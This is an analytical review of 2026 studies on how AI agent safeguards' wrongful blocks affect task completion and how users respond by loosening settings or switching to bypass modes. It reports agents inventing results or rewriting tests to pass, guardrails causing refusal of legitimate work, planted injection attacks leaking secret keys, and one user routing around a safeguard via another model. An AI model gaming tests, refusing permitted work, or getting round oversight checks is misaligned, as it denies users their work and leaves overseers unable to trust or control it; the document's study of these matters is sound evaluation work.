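In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) tracked what agents did after each denial. Their safeguard checks every tool call against rules written in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. They tested five fairly small Qwen models on 278 simulated customer-service tasks in retail, airlines and telecom. When agents were told only that the call had not run, 30% of denials were followed by an attempt at the same call, which the safeguard refused again. The share was 22% when agents were told which rule they had broken and given a hint.

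After bare denials, agents met the missing requirement and got the action approved for only 34 of 620 denied actions (5.5%). When the denial included the rule and a hint, they did so for 48 of 526 (9.1%). Most of these denials were rightful, because the agents were breaking the shop's or the airline's rules. In 344 of the 1,613 denials there was nothing to retry, since the action was already done or the rules forbade it outright. These percentages therefore can't be used to estimate how often agents recover from wrongful blocks, and stronger models would probably do better. Even with a hint, the agents made about 1.4 blocked attempts per denied action.

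For more capable agents, the best evidence comes from restrictions that stay in place for a whole task. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) ran twelve coding agents on 89 command-line tasks, three times each, with and without operating-system limits on network access, files and privileges. When an agent hit a limit, it saw an ordinary error with no explanation. Under the strictest limits, every agent's success rate fell by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and its cost per task rose by 16% to 167%.

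The loss of success and the rise in cost did not move together. Grok 4.5 lost the least success but had the largest rise in cost, while GPT-5.6 Luna had the smallest rise in cost but lost 18.0 points of success. Most of the extra failures came from runs that used up their time or finished with a wrong solution, and few came from runs that stopped early. These limits are not a classifier's mistakes. Seven of the 89 tasks had no permitted solution, but the researchers had a working solution within the limits for each of the other 82.

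Anthropic's statement is therefore plausible when the blocked action has a close substitute, such as a deletion that is allowed once the agent writes out the full path. It is wrong when the block covers something the task requires, because every retry is blocked for the same reason.

### Running the same tasks twice

Agents also fail tasks when no safeguard intervenes, so counting the tasks lost to a safeguard requires a comparison. In a paired test, an evaluator runs the same harmless tasks with and without the safeguard, using the same starting state and the same checks on the results. The net loss is the number of tasks the agent solves only without the safeguard minus the number it solves only with it.

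Chance produces many of these differences. Sankar and colleagues compared denials with and without explanations for their largest model and got different results on 73 tasks. In 51 of those tasks, neither run contained a denial, and the results differed because the simulated customer or the model said something different. An evaluator can average out this variation by running each task several times.

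The same researchers also tried to remove the randomness. In a second experiment, they started both runs from one saved state and had the model always choose its most likely next word. A run with the safeguard should then match the run without it until the first block, and about 83% of the pairs they replayed matched exactly.

For each task that the agent solved only without the safeguard, the evaluator then finds the first intervention and records its reason. The first intervention is a sensible one to blame because it is the earliest point at which the safeguard could have changed the result. It is not always the cause, because an agent can recover from the first block and fail at the fifth. To find out whether a particular block caused the failure, the evaluator would have to lift it and run the task again.

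The final check also has to accept unusual ways of completing the task. Davidovich and colleagues found five tasks whose automatic checks required details the task never specified. On one of them, no agent passed under the strictest limits. After the researchers broadened the check, 81% of the same runs passed, so the original check had been counting recoveries as failures.

### Blocks that remove the only route

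The steepest loss in the 2026 tests came from a safeguard that let agents read the customer's own records and public data but never change anything. Sankar and colleagues tested it on DTap, a benchmark that simulates workplaces such as a travel agency, a bank and a law office. Across six domains, success on harmless tasks fell from 60.2% (1,669 of 2,771 runs) to 24.3% (636 of 2,613). They report a seventh domain, medicine, separately because the safeguard there refused even to register patients.

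The second total is smaller because the researchers dropped runs they could not score, many of them conversations that had grown too long for the model. Counting the additional dropped runs as failures would lower 24.3% to 23.0%.

The safeguard's first intervention in a run accounts for almost all of the lost successes. Across the six domains, the agent succeeded without the safeguard and failed with it in 926 runs. In 810 of these, the first intervention stopped a change that the agent had no authority to make, such as a booking, a trade or an email. In 103, the safeguard blocked a call because it could not determine what the call would do or lacked some other fact. In the remaining 13, it never intervened, so chance explains the difference.

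The safeguard applied its policy correctly, but its blocks on bookings and trades were still wrongful because the policy was too narrow for the work. The resulting loss in task success varied widely by domain. In telecom, where harmless tasks rarely require a change, success was 75.1% without the safeguard and 75.3% with it. In travel it fell from 66.6% to zero, and in finance from 86.7% to zero. The pooled fall from 60.2% to 24.3% mostly reflects how many of the tasks needed to write something, so it is not a forecast for a safeguard that allows most writes.

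In *HarnessSecurity-Bench*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern when they switched the built-in safeguards of six coding tools on and off. With the network cut off, the share of task requirements that agents met fell by 24.5 percentage points. Of the 162 requirements lost, 161 needed the network, and results on local code fell only from 437 of 480 to 436. Read-only mode lowered the share by 34.0 points, nearly all of it on requirements to change files. Allowing only listed commands lowered it by 1.5 points.

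Other safeguards in that study raised the figure. Restrictions on file paths and on outside tools each added half a point or less, while forbidding listed dangerous commands added 5.2 points. Part of that gain arose because the test environments contained planted attacks that could spoil the work if they succeeded. Some agents had been tricked into copying a secret key into their reports. Each safeguard was tested on its own set of two to four tasks, so the differences between safeguards partly reflect differences between tasks.

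Zhu and colleagues also tested a reviewing model, which is closer to the safeguards in Claude Code and Codex. Agents met 95.4% of the requirements with automatic approval of every request and 77.1% when a separate Qwen model reviewed the requests. The reviewer also cut the success rate of the planted attacks from 95.6% to 29.2%. The 18-point drop in requirements met is a poor estimate for ordinary use, because the reviewer was not any vendor's own and the comparison rests on two tasks full of misleading instructions.

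A safeguard can also remove a capability before the task starts. In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, Noyan (2026) tested classifiers that predict from a task's description which of fifteen permissions the agent will need, such as reading a database or sending external email. On 100 tasks from an invented company, a small fine-tuned model withheld at least one necessary permission in 21% of tasks, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 11%. But Haiku also granted an unnecessary permission in 42% of tasks, compared with 23% for the small model.

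Noyan decided beforehand that a usable classifier should withhold a needed permission in fewer than 10% of tasks and be right in at least 90% of its grants, averaged across permissions. No setting of either model met both conditions. Noyan did not run the tasks, so the 21% and 11% are shares of tasks where problems were expected, not observed. In practice, some of those tasks would fail and others would lead to a question to the user.

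### How closely completion follows the false positive rate

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, measured both false positives and task completion for simulated household robots that a language model controls. Without a guardrail, the agent completed 64.77% of 300 harmless tasks. Their false positive rate is the share of harmless tasks, not actions, that a guardrail interrupts.

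If every interrupted task failed and guardrails interrupted easy and hard tasks equally often, the completion rate would equal 64.77% multiplied by the share of tasks that the guardrail does not interrupt. The table compares this simple prediction with the published results for six guardrail set-ups.

| Guardrail | False positive rate | Predicted completion | Actual completion |
|---|---|---|---|
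| AgentSpec | 3.4% | 62.6% | 63.8% |
| Llama Guard, text and image | 11.7% | 57.2% | 57.9% |
| EMBGuard, text and image | 19.4% | 52.2% | 50.5% |
| Llama Guard, text only | 21.7% | 50.7% | 53.0% |
| EMBGuard, text only | 31.1% | 44.6% | 45.8% |
| RoboSafe | 91.0% | 5.8% | 11.3% |

For the first five, the prediction is within about two points. A wrongful block in this setting usually made the whole task fail, which makes sense for guardrails that end the attempt when they intervene. RoboSafe can have the agent make a new plan instead, and the agent did better than predicted there, but by this calculation it still completed only about 6% of the tasks that RoboSafe interrupted.

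There is indirect evidence that coding agents recover from most wrongful blocks, or at least get an answer from the user. If every wrongful block ended the task, Anthropic's 0.4% rate would make about a third of otherwise successful sessions with 100 reviewed actions fail, and users would certainly notice losses that large.

False positives and task completion are also linked when only the safeguard's training changes. Zheng and colleagues trained StepGuard in two ways, one of which gave extra weight to whichever kind of action, safe or unsafe, the model was currently judging less accurately. That version made fewer false positives. Completion rose from 85.3% to 90.7% on AgentDojo, a benchmark of errands such as email, banking and travel booking, and from 60.0% to 66.7% on AgentDyn, which has longer and less predictable tasks. The attack success rate rose by 0.3 points on each.

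Compared with no safeguard, the better version did not reduce task completion on AgentDojo (89.7% without, 90.7% with) but reduced it by 6.6 points on AgentDyn. On the harmless tasks of a third benchmark, AgentHarm, completion fell from 70.9% to 52.8%. The published average loss of 2.8 points covers only AgentDojo and AgentDyn. The AgentDyn and AgentHarm results are more relevant to a company that plans to give its agents long, changeable tasks.

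### When a safeguard also prevents failures

The paired results so far cover only, or almost only, harmless work. In a test that also contains traps, a safeguard can leave some harmless work undone and still raise the number of tasks that end well. In *AGENTGUARD*, Dai and Wang (2026) wrote fifteen guardrails from records of coding agents' past failures and gave them as instructions to Claude Code, running on Claude Haiku 4.5. The guardrails can't block actions, so any refusal comes from the agent. Dai and Wang ran 100 programming tasks three times with the guardrails and three times without. Each task contained one planted problem, such as an unsafe request or a missing file, among otherwise legitimate steps.

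With the guard, the share of runs in which the agent completed all the legitimate work fell from 49% (147 of 300) to 42% (126 of 300). The fall was not statistically significant (p = 0.199), but the 95% interval runs from a loss of 17 points to a gain of 3, so a large loss is still possible. The agent also refused or abandoned legitimate work in 58 of the 300 guarded runs and in none of the unguarded runs, so the guard almost certainly did some harm to ordinary work.

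Successful completion, which required finishing the legitimate work and handling the planted problem without misbehaving, rose from 21.7% to 35.0%, a statistically significant increase. Agents without the guardrails often finished the legitimate steps but also invented a result or rewrote a test to make it pass.

Dai and Wang had three reviewers judge what the guardrails had done in each run. The guardrails prevented misbehaviour in 129 runs, but in 29 of these they also caused some legitimate work to be lost. In another 26 runs they caused such losses without any gain in safety. Legitimate work was therefore lost in 55 runs, yet the number of runs with all legitimate work complete fell by only 21. Some other runs must have gone better than their counterparts without guardrails, through the guardrails' help or luck. Reporting only the net change would miss more than half of the runs in which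 a user lost something.

Every one of these tasks contained a trap, whereas harmful actions are rare in ordinary work. The 13-point gain would shrink towards zero as traps became rarer, but the loss of legitimate work need not shrink nearly as fast. The reviewers could also see which runs had the guardrails, which may have influenced their judgements.

### Which harmless actions safeguards stop

Wrongful blocks are easier to fix when they share a cause. Zheng and colleagues read all 307 false positives that StepGuard made on their test sets and assigned each to one main cause.

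| Cause | False positives | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless use of a sensitive tool | 134 | 43.6% |
| Suspicious content that the agent handled safely | 79 | 25.7% |
| Clumsy work mistaken for a safety risk | 64 | 20.8% |
| Authorised action on an outside service | 10 | 3.3% |
| Broad action within the user's permission | 5 | 1.6% |
| Other | 15 | 4.9% |

The largest group of wrongly blocked actions resemble dangerous ones because they use the same tools. Training on harmless uses of those tools did not prevent these blocks. In the second group, the session contained something suspicious, such as instructions planted by an attacker, but the agent ignored it and did what the user wanted. A safeguard that blocks such a session is reacting to what the agent read, not what it did. The third group includes inefficient plans and irrelevant steps, which a user might find annoying but not dangerous.

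Only fifteen errors came from failing to recognise that the user had permitted an outside or broad action. This low count may reflect the test sets more than the safeguards, since Anthropic found pushes to a team's own repositories among the most common false positives in Claude Code. StepGuard also judged recorded sessions, some already complete, so none of these errors stopped a live agent. The table ranks the causes but doesn't show which led to the most lost work.

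The right response to a wrongful block depends on its cause. An agent blocked for using a sensitive tool for a harmless purpose may be able to show what the action will affect. If suspicious content that the agent had already ignored triggered the block, the agent has nothing to correct, so a retry is likely to fail unless the safeguard evaluates the action itself.

### What makes recovery more likely

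Telling an agent why its action was blocked seems to help modestly. In Sankar and colleagues' customer-service tests, agents completed 72.7% of tasks without a safeguard, 68.9% with bare denials, and 70.9% when denials named the broken rule and gave a hint. The improvement from the explanation could be chance (p = 0.13), but it appeared in four of the five models, and the fall in repeated calls also suggests that the explanation helped.

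When agents had an action denied, they solved about three quarters of the tasks in which they eventually got a denied action approved and about 35% of the tasks in which they never did. Both figures were nearly the same with and without an explanation, so explanations helped by getting more denied actions approved. An explanation doesn't help if the rule leaves the agent no permitted way to proceed. In retail, success fell by 7.9 points even with explanations. One likely cause is a rule that lets the agent modify each order only once, which is stricter than the shop's own policy. That rule and one other were the only reason for 164 of the 1,702 stopped calls, and those stops were wrongful under the shop's policy.

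A safeguard can also propose a permitted version of the action. Sankar and colleagues built a search that makes small changes to a denied call and proves that the policy would accept the result. It found an acceptable change for 88 of the 252 denials caused by a wrong value in the call, typically in two milliseconds. In 64 of the 88, the change was to send a refund to the original payment method instead of another one. The researchers ran the search after the sessions had finished, so no agent has yet used its suggestions. Agents had found the same change themselves in 22 of the 88 cases, and 16 of those tasks succeeded, compared with 7 of the other 66. Agents that find the fix are probably better at the rest of the task too, so suggesting it to the others might not raise their success rate to the same level.

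A narrower block can prevent the problem. In Noyan's study, a backup rule barred any agent that could read uploaded files from making web requests, to keep file contents from leaking. Nearly every agent could read uploaded files, whether or not its task involved any. If the classifier failed and only the fixed rules remained, they would block 28 of 90 data-analysis tasks, 20 of 90 security tasks and 9 of 150 engineering tasks. Of these 57 tasks, 56 did not need to both read uploaded files and make web requests.

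A rule that blocked an agent only if it had used one permission and then tried to use the other would have spared those 56. Noyan did not build this version. It would leave the agent with both permissions, so an attacker who got past the check could still use them.

When the agent has no permitted way to complete the task, the outcome depends on how quickly someone can approve the action. Of the 1,613 denials in the customer-service tests, 185 occurred because the customer had not given approval, which the agent could have obtained by asking one question. A user at the keyboard may answer within seconds, but an unattended agent may wait all night. None of these studies measured the delay, so a log should record when the agent asked and when the answer came.

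An agent waiting on a blocked step can reduce the delay by finishing everything that does not depend on it. Dai and Wang identified failure to do this as the main remaining weakness of their guardrails. In the storage-server example, an agent that keeps working has fixed the test by the time the user approves the upload, so only the report is late.

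## How users respond: loosened settings, disabled safeguards and abandonment

A wrongful block delays or prevents one task, but the user's reaction can last much longer. If a safeguard wrongly stops an agent from uploading a test report, the user may approve the agent's later requests without reading them, write a rule that allows every upload, restart the agent with its checks off, or switch to another product. Careless approval lowers the catch rate of permission prompts. The other reactions lower coverage, the share of agent activity that runs with the safeguard on.

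Most of the figures on these reactions come from Anthropic and OpenAI, and nearly all concern permission prompts. Each company released its figures while introducing an automatic reviewer to replace prompts, so each had a reason to make prompts look bad.

### Approving without reading

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from 93% in its March report. The company takes this as a sign that many users approve by reflex, but a user who read and judged every prompt correctly would also approve nearly all of them if nearly all the actions were harmless.

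Anthropic contrasts the 97% with how users respond to plans, the outlines of work that Claude Code can show them for approval before it starts. Users reject 39% of plans. But according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, a user who rejects a plan stays in planning mode and tells the agent what to change. Rejecting a plan is an ordinary way to improve it, so the gap between 39% and 3% exaggerates the difference in attention.

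Users appear more careful in surveys. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 more, 107 of whom answered the questions on permissions. Of those, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skim them, and 20.6% approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Most (76.6%) said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. The sample came from professional contacts and social media, and people tend to overrate their own diligence, so respondents were probably less careful than these percentages suggest.

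An evaluator can test whether users pay attention to permission prompts by planting a dangerous request among ordinary ones. Anthropic did this in a coding study with 1,053 paid testers hired through a research vendor. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage. Testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of them. Anthropic also published enough about the overlap between the two to calculate how often both, only one or neither stopped a command.

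| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode let through. Requiring the testers' approval in addition to auto mode's would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers' refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's stayed flat.

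The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, not on their own projects, so a destructive command threatened nothing they cared about. The 13.6% figure therefore probably understates how often developers would refuse the same command on a live system. The testers also knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, which may have made them more careful than usual. I don't expect either effect to close a 75-point gap.

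The decline from 17% to 5% is harder to interpret. Tiredness or habit could explain it, but so could selection, because people who click quickly get through more prompts. Anthropic does not report how many testers reached 50 prompts, how the vendor chose when to show the dangerous one, or the false positive rate for the testers or auto mode in this study. A reviewer that refused everything would have scored 100%, so the result shows that auto mode catches more dangerous actions than people do, but not how much harmless work it blocks in doing so.

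People can do better when prompts are few and easy to understand. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports a study in which 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions, such as purchases and emails, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The published figures imply that participants who approved each action separately stopped about 60% of those seven. The comparison with Anthropic's study is loose because the people and actions differed, but it suggests that 13.6% is not a fixed limit on human attention.

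Auto mode also did better in real sessions, though this is weaker evidence. Anthropic took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged and had a model grade the harm in each. Among manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained production-level harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. But users choose their mode, and one engineer at Gusto told Vorwerck that he switches out of auto mode when working on production infrastructure and checks each call by hand. If others do the same, manual sessions include more of the work where mistakes are serious.

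Measuring response time takes less effort than planting requests. An evaluator records how long each prompt stays on screen and compares that with the length of the command. Approving a long, unfamiliar command within half a second suggests the user didn't read it. Users can reasonably approve the project's usual test command that quickly, so the measure works only if the evaluator separates commands the user has seen before from new ones.

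### Writing broad allow rules

An allow rule can exempt one harmless command, such as the one that runs the project's tests, or almost everything, as a rule for `python` does. Anthropic found that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had manually created an allow rule for shell commands, and that this share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks.

Anthropic adds that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% have rules for interpreters such as Python or Node, which amount to nearly the same thing. Its wording doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all active users or only of users with a rule, so the share of active users with effectively unlimited rules could be about 48% or about 24%. The growth in the share of users with a rule is also ambiguous. Rules stay in the settings until someone deletes them, so that share would rise over time even if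 users' patience with prompts stayed the same.

Trębacz and colleagues found the same habit at OpenAI, where a sizable minority of internal users let every command beginning with `python` run outside the sandbox. One settings file gave the agent standing approval to launch another copy of Codex with its protections off.

Some users probably don't realise how much they have allowed. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a review of approval designs, notes that "always allow" options reduce fatigue but silently widen what the agent is trusted to do. Many prompts show only the raw command, which makes it hard to judge a single action, let alone every future action of the same kind.

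When Yan asked participants to write their rules before the agent started, they hardly loosened anything, choosing "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules. The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but this group stopped less overreach than the group that approved every action. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went through, participants approved 133 at the time, and only 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. Participants had little time to tire of prompts in a single simulated day, though, and the developers in Anthropic's data may have written their rules after weeks of them.

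To measure this response, an organisation can collect its users' settings files and test each rule against a fixed list of safe and dangerous commands. A rule counts as broad if it allows the dangerous ones, whatever its wording. The organisation also needs to know how much activity each rule covers. Claude Code can export a record of every permission decision, and according to Anthropic's documentation, one field distinguishes approvals by a settings file from a user's one-time and permanent approvals. The share of actions approved by a settings file is more informative than the share of users with a rule, because one rule on a heavy user's machine can cover thousands of actions.

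An evaluator can learn much less about wrongful blocks from allow rules in auto mode, because auto mode suspends the broadest rules. A user can't get past a wrongful block by exempting all of Python. The user can correct the mistake, for example by approving a retry or writing a narrow exception, or can leave auto mode and get the broad rules back. An evaluator should count corrections and exits separately, because a correction leaves the safeguard on.

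### Switching to bypass mode

Bypass mode removes nearly all the checks at once. In Claude Code, the user's own deny rules still apply, and there are a few actions that no mode approves automatically. Codex's equivalent is Full Access. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in bypass mode, and that 62% of users have either used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command.

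The 62% figure is a poor measure of disabled safeguards because it combines people who turned off every check with people who once exempted a single, perhaps harmless, command. The 25% figure is more useful, but it counts sessions, not people, so a few heavy users could account for much of it. Some of those sessions may also have run on disposable machines where the agent could reach nothing valuable. Several practitioners told Salerno and colleagues in interviews that they watch an agent less closely when a sandbox limits it.

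OpenAI attributes the switch to friction. Before Auto-review, Codex users had to choose between a default mode that often asked for approval and Full Access, which never asked. According to Trębacz and colleagues, the default mode's restrictions frustrated users and often made long background sessions impossible, so users chose Full Access. In that mode, the local environment enforces no rules, although OpenAI still trains the model to follow its policies. Trębacz and colleagues don't say how many users switched or how they learned users' reasons. Their account is plausible and they are close to the product, but they wrote it to introduce Auto-review.

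Customer accounts are consistent with this. Anthropic says Gusto adopted auto mode because permission fatigue was pushing engineers towards bypassing checks entirely. At Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, engineers disliked approving prompts, but the company considered it too dangerous to let them skip permissions. Before auto mode existed, one Nuro engineer had begun building a tool that sent each action to a small model for approval. Both accounts appear in Anthropic's marketing, which is unlikely to include a customer whose engineers stopped using auto mode because it blocked too much.

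Bypass also becomes more common with experience, whether or not anything has gone wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports an Anthropic study in which new users automatically approved everything in about 20% of sessions and users granted more autonomy as they gained experience. Experienced users have also met more blocks, so comparing users with many blocks to users with few would show a link between blocks and bypass even if blocks had no effect.

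Some users never adopted a safeguard. While designing a new sandbox, Prasakis (2026, *SideKernel*) informally surveyed 68 users of coding agents. Of these, 26 used a sandbox, 7 had stopped and 35 had never used one. Among the 35, 60% had never considered it, and about a quarter thought the security benefit wasn't worth the effort. Former and current users complained most about networking, setup and sharing files with the rest of the machine, all of which can make a sandbox stop harmless work. Inconvenience therefore seems to explain why some users go without a sandbox, but in this small sample three times as many people had never considered one as had given one up.

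Evidence of the resulting damage is mainly anecdotal. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval prompt was too uninformative to help. The 80 reports are 28% of the total, but estimating the risk of automatic approval would also require knowing what share of all sessions used it.

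To measure switching, an evaluator can start with mode changes. Elastic, whose software collects and searches logs, lists a Claude Code event that records the old mode, the new mode and what triggered the change. An evaluator who relied on this event alone would miss many important switches, because Claude Code offers bypass mode during a session only if the user enabled it beforehand, usually at launch. A user who is wrongly blocked in an ordinary session may have to quit and restart, and the switch then appears as a new session on the same project that begins in bypass mode a minute later.

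The log also needs to record whether each change loosens or tightens oversight. The Gusto engineer who leaves auto mode to check production work by hand is being more careful, and so is a Nuro engineer who switches to manual approval before his agent posts reviews of colleagues' code. Counting every exit from auto mode as a disabled safeguard would wrongly record both switches as lost coverage.

Coverage should be measured as a share of actions rather than sessions. Suppose a quarter of sessions run in bypass mode and each contains twice as many actions as a normal session, which is plausible if people turn off checks for long jobs. Then 40% of actions run without the safeguard, although only 25% of sessions do.

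### Leaving the product

No public data set links wrongful blocks to users leaving an agent product. The closest study, *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026), followed tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers from January to April 2026. Engineers counted as retained if they used GitHub's Copilot CLI, a command-line coding agent, on at least 5 of the first 14 days. The study's predictors included colleagues' use, earlier use of AI tools and how much code the engineer shipped, but not blocks or permission settings.

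Murphy-Hill and colleagues found that engineers who already used Copilot inside their code editor were more likely to try the command-line version, but their odds of staying with it were 12% to 15% lower. The researchers suggest that these engineers had a familiar tool to fall back on. If so, wrongful blocks should drive away more users when a substitute is at hand, much as shoppers can use another card after a decline. The study did not test this, and the researchers work for the company that owns GitHub.

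Subscription data show that people move between products, but don't record why. YipitData, which tracks purchases through emailed receipts, followed people who were paying for ChatGPT at the end of 2025. Six months later, 80.4% of those who paid only for ChatGPT were still subscribed, compared with 72.5% of those who also paid for Claude. Of the 2,439 people who had both, 24.7% had kept only Claude and 5.0% only ChatGPT. A subscription covers both chat and coding agents, so price, model quality or a preference for one company's chatbot could explain these moves just as well as blocks could.

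Users can also abandon a tool for one kind of work and keep it for the rest. *Fuck your AI safeguards* (./techtipsy, 2026), a developer's post from November, describes how Claude Code found a security flaw in the developer's own product that needed a one-line fix, and a safeguard then stopped the work. Applying for an exemption meant waiting several business days and handing over identity documents, with no guarantee of approval. The developer finished the fix with an openly available model from another host.

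This is one person's account, and the safeguard was a restriction on security work, not a classifier judging whether the user had authorised an action. Still, it shows how retention figures can miss partial abandonment. The post mentions no cancelled subscription, so its author could still appear in those figures as a satisfied customer. To detect partial abandonment, a company has to track the kinds of task each user brings and notice when one kind disappears after a block.

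### Prompts and refusals

These figures cover users' reactions to permission prompts, mostly for harmless actions. A wrongful refusal is different because it may block the only way to get the result. Refusals are also much rarer. In OpenAI's snapshot, seven denials, three of which reached the user, replaced 720 prompts. A user who turns off prompts after hundreds of interruptions might tolerate three refusals, or might resent them more because each one stops something important.

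The companies' figures therefore can't show that wrongful blocks drive users to bypass mode. Replacing 720 prompts with seven denials could instead bring people back from bypass mode and raise coverage overall, even with some wrongful denials among the seven. Anthropic's settings data can't show whether this happened, because they predate August 14, 2026, when auto mode began to become the default.

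Auto mode can also bring back approval prompts, because Claude Code returns an interactive user to manual approval when a session reaches the limit on repeated blocks. A cluster of wrongful blocks can therefore expose the user to both blocks and prompts within a few minutes. To separate their effects, an evaluator has to record which came last before the user changed a setting. In an unattended run, current versions skip the blocked action and continue, while earlier versions ended the run.

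### Designs that isolate a wrongful block

The most direct experiment would randomise wrongful blocks. When the safeguard blocks an action, a slower and more accurate reviewer immediately checks it. If the reviewer finds the action harmless and authorised, the system lets it through for a random half of users and keeps the block for the rest. Because assignment is random, any later difference in settings or retention can be attributed to the wrongful block. The reviewer has to answer within seconds, since a long wait would also act as a block. The design covers only mistakes the reviewer can recognise, so it misses blocks that are wrong for reasons only the user knows.

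Such an experiment needs many users. Suppose 25% of users would start a bypass session within a month of the experiment's start, and a wrongful block raises that to 27%. Detecting that increase at the usual 80% power and 5% significance level takes about 7,500 users per group. Detecting a rise to 30% takes about 1,250. The company in the running example, with 4,000 wrongful blocks in 10,000 sessions, could assign at most 2,000 users to each group, even if every block fell on a different user. It could reliably detect only a rise of about four points or more. The companies that sell the agents have far more users and could easily run this test.

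A staggered change of threshold is simpler to run. A company moves its teams to a stricter or looser setting in random order, a few each week, and tracks allow rules, bypass sessions and active days throughout. Comparing teams that have moved with those still waiting separates the effect of the change from the effects of holidays and new model releases. For a classifier that outputs only yes or no, the company would vary the rules or instructions instead of a numerical threshold.

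Changing the threshold also changes the number of rightful blocks and misses, so the test measures the effect of the whole setting. To get closer to the effect of wrongful blocks, the evaluator can label a sample of blocks before and after the change and check whether bypass rose most in the teams whose wrongful blocks rose most. It makes sense to randomise whole teams because colleagues copy one another. Murphy-Hill and colleagues found that engineers were much more likely to try the new tool if others under the same senior manager already used it, though they could not tell imitation from similar people working together. With teams of ten and a within-team correlation of 0.05 in behaviour, the test needs about 45% more users than one that randomises individuals.

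Anthropic has already staggered a different kind of change, making auto mode the default first on its individual and Team plans and later for enterprise customers and users on cloud platforms. The company could compare the share of bypass sessions in each group before and after that group's switch to see whether bypass use fell. Users who had already chosen a default kept it unless they accepted a one-time offer to switch, so the comparison would mostly cover people who had never chosen one. It would measure the effect of replacing prompts with a classifier, including the classifier's wrongful blocks.

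Without any experiment, an evaluator can compare each user's behaviour before and after a block. Murphy-Hill and colleagues used this approach to estimate how agent use affected the amount of code that engineers merged, comparing each engineer's heavier weeks with their own weeks of no use. A version for wrongful blocks could be

log E[*y*] = *a* + *t* + *βW* + *γR* + *δN*,

where *y* is the number of bypass sessions that one user starts in one week, *a* is a constant for that user and *t* is a constant for that week. *W* and *R* are the wrongful and rightful blocks the user met in the previous week, and *N* is the number of actions the safeguard reviewed for that user. The user's constant absorbs lasting traits such as a liking for risk, and *N* allows for busy weeks producing more blocks of every kind. If *β* is larger than *γ*, users react more strongly to wrongful blocks than to rightful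 ones.

This comparison can still mislead. A user who starts a risky migration may meet more blocks and also want bypass mode for the migration itself. Blocks and bypass use also both rise with experience, so the model needs a term for how long each person has used the product. One check is whether blocks "predict" bypass sessions in the week before the blocks occurred. Blocks can't cause earlier sessions, so an apparent effect would reveal a hidden common cause. Murphy-Hill and colleagues ran a similar check on another part of their study. They pretended that the rollout had happened three months early and found no effect at the false date, as they should have.

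The Microsoft study counted users as retained if they were active on 5 days out of 14. An evaluator can apply this definition to the 14 days starting with a block, leaving out anyone blocked in the last 14 days of the data because their window is incomplete. The study ended before Microsoft announced that it would withdraw most engineers' Claude Code licences, because engineers forced to change tools would have looked like those who chose to. An evaluator also has to exclude such cases, along with people who changed jobs or finished a project. The evaluator can ask the remaining users who stopped using the agent why they did, ideally within days, while they still remember which block it was.

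## What false declines in card payments cost

Banks and shops have used automatic fraud checks since the late 1990s. A false decline happens when one of these checks refuses a payment by the rightful cardholder. False declines are easier to price than agents' wrongful blocks because every payment has an amount and cardholders report fraud to get their money back. Card payments also provide the best-known evidence that false positives cost more than the harm the checks guard against. A 2015 estimate put wrongly declined payments at $118 billion a year, compared with $9 billion of card fraud.

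### Why legitimate payments fail

When someone pays online, the shop can screen the order with its own fraud filter. The shop's bank then sends the payment request through the card network to the issuer, the bank that gave the shopper the card. The issuer approves or declines it almost at once. Typically, a model gives the payment a risk score, experts' rules add further tests, and analysts working around the clock investigate the alerts (Wedge, Kanter and colleagues, 2017, *Solving the "false positives" problem in fraud prediction*).

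Fraud filters flag departures from habit, so they can block honest customers who do something new. *Investigation of 3-D Secure's Model for Fraud Detection* (2020) tested this on 3-D Secure, a system for checking online card payers. An ordinary payment from the home region had less than a 5% chance of being declined. Changing the data that identified the buyer's computer raised the chance to about 50%, and so did raising the amount to $406. Paying from Germany, with nothing else unusual, raised it to between 50% and 60%, and adding either of the other changes made a decline almost certain. The experiment was small, so the percentages are rough, but an honest customer buying an expensive present on holiday abroad would show much the same pattern.

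In a September 2024 survey of 2,261 US consumers, reported in PYMNTS's *How People Pay*, 12% had a payment declined in the previous 30 days. People who were short of money were far more likely to be among them, so a count of all declines includes correct ones and can't be used as a count of false declines.

### Who loses what

A shopper whose valid payment is declined loses time and perhaps the purchase, but can often pay with another card. If the sale is lost, the shop loses its profit on it. For a coat that the shop buys for $70 and sells for $100, that is $30. If a thief buys the coat online with a stolen card, the shop usually has to refund the cardholder after the coat has gone, and so loses $70 plus any dispute fee. For a software download that costs almost nothing to supply, a false decline costs the shop more than the fraud would.

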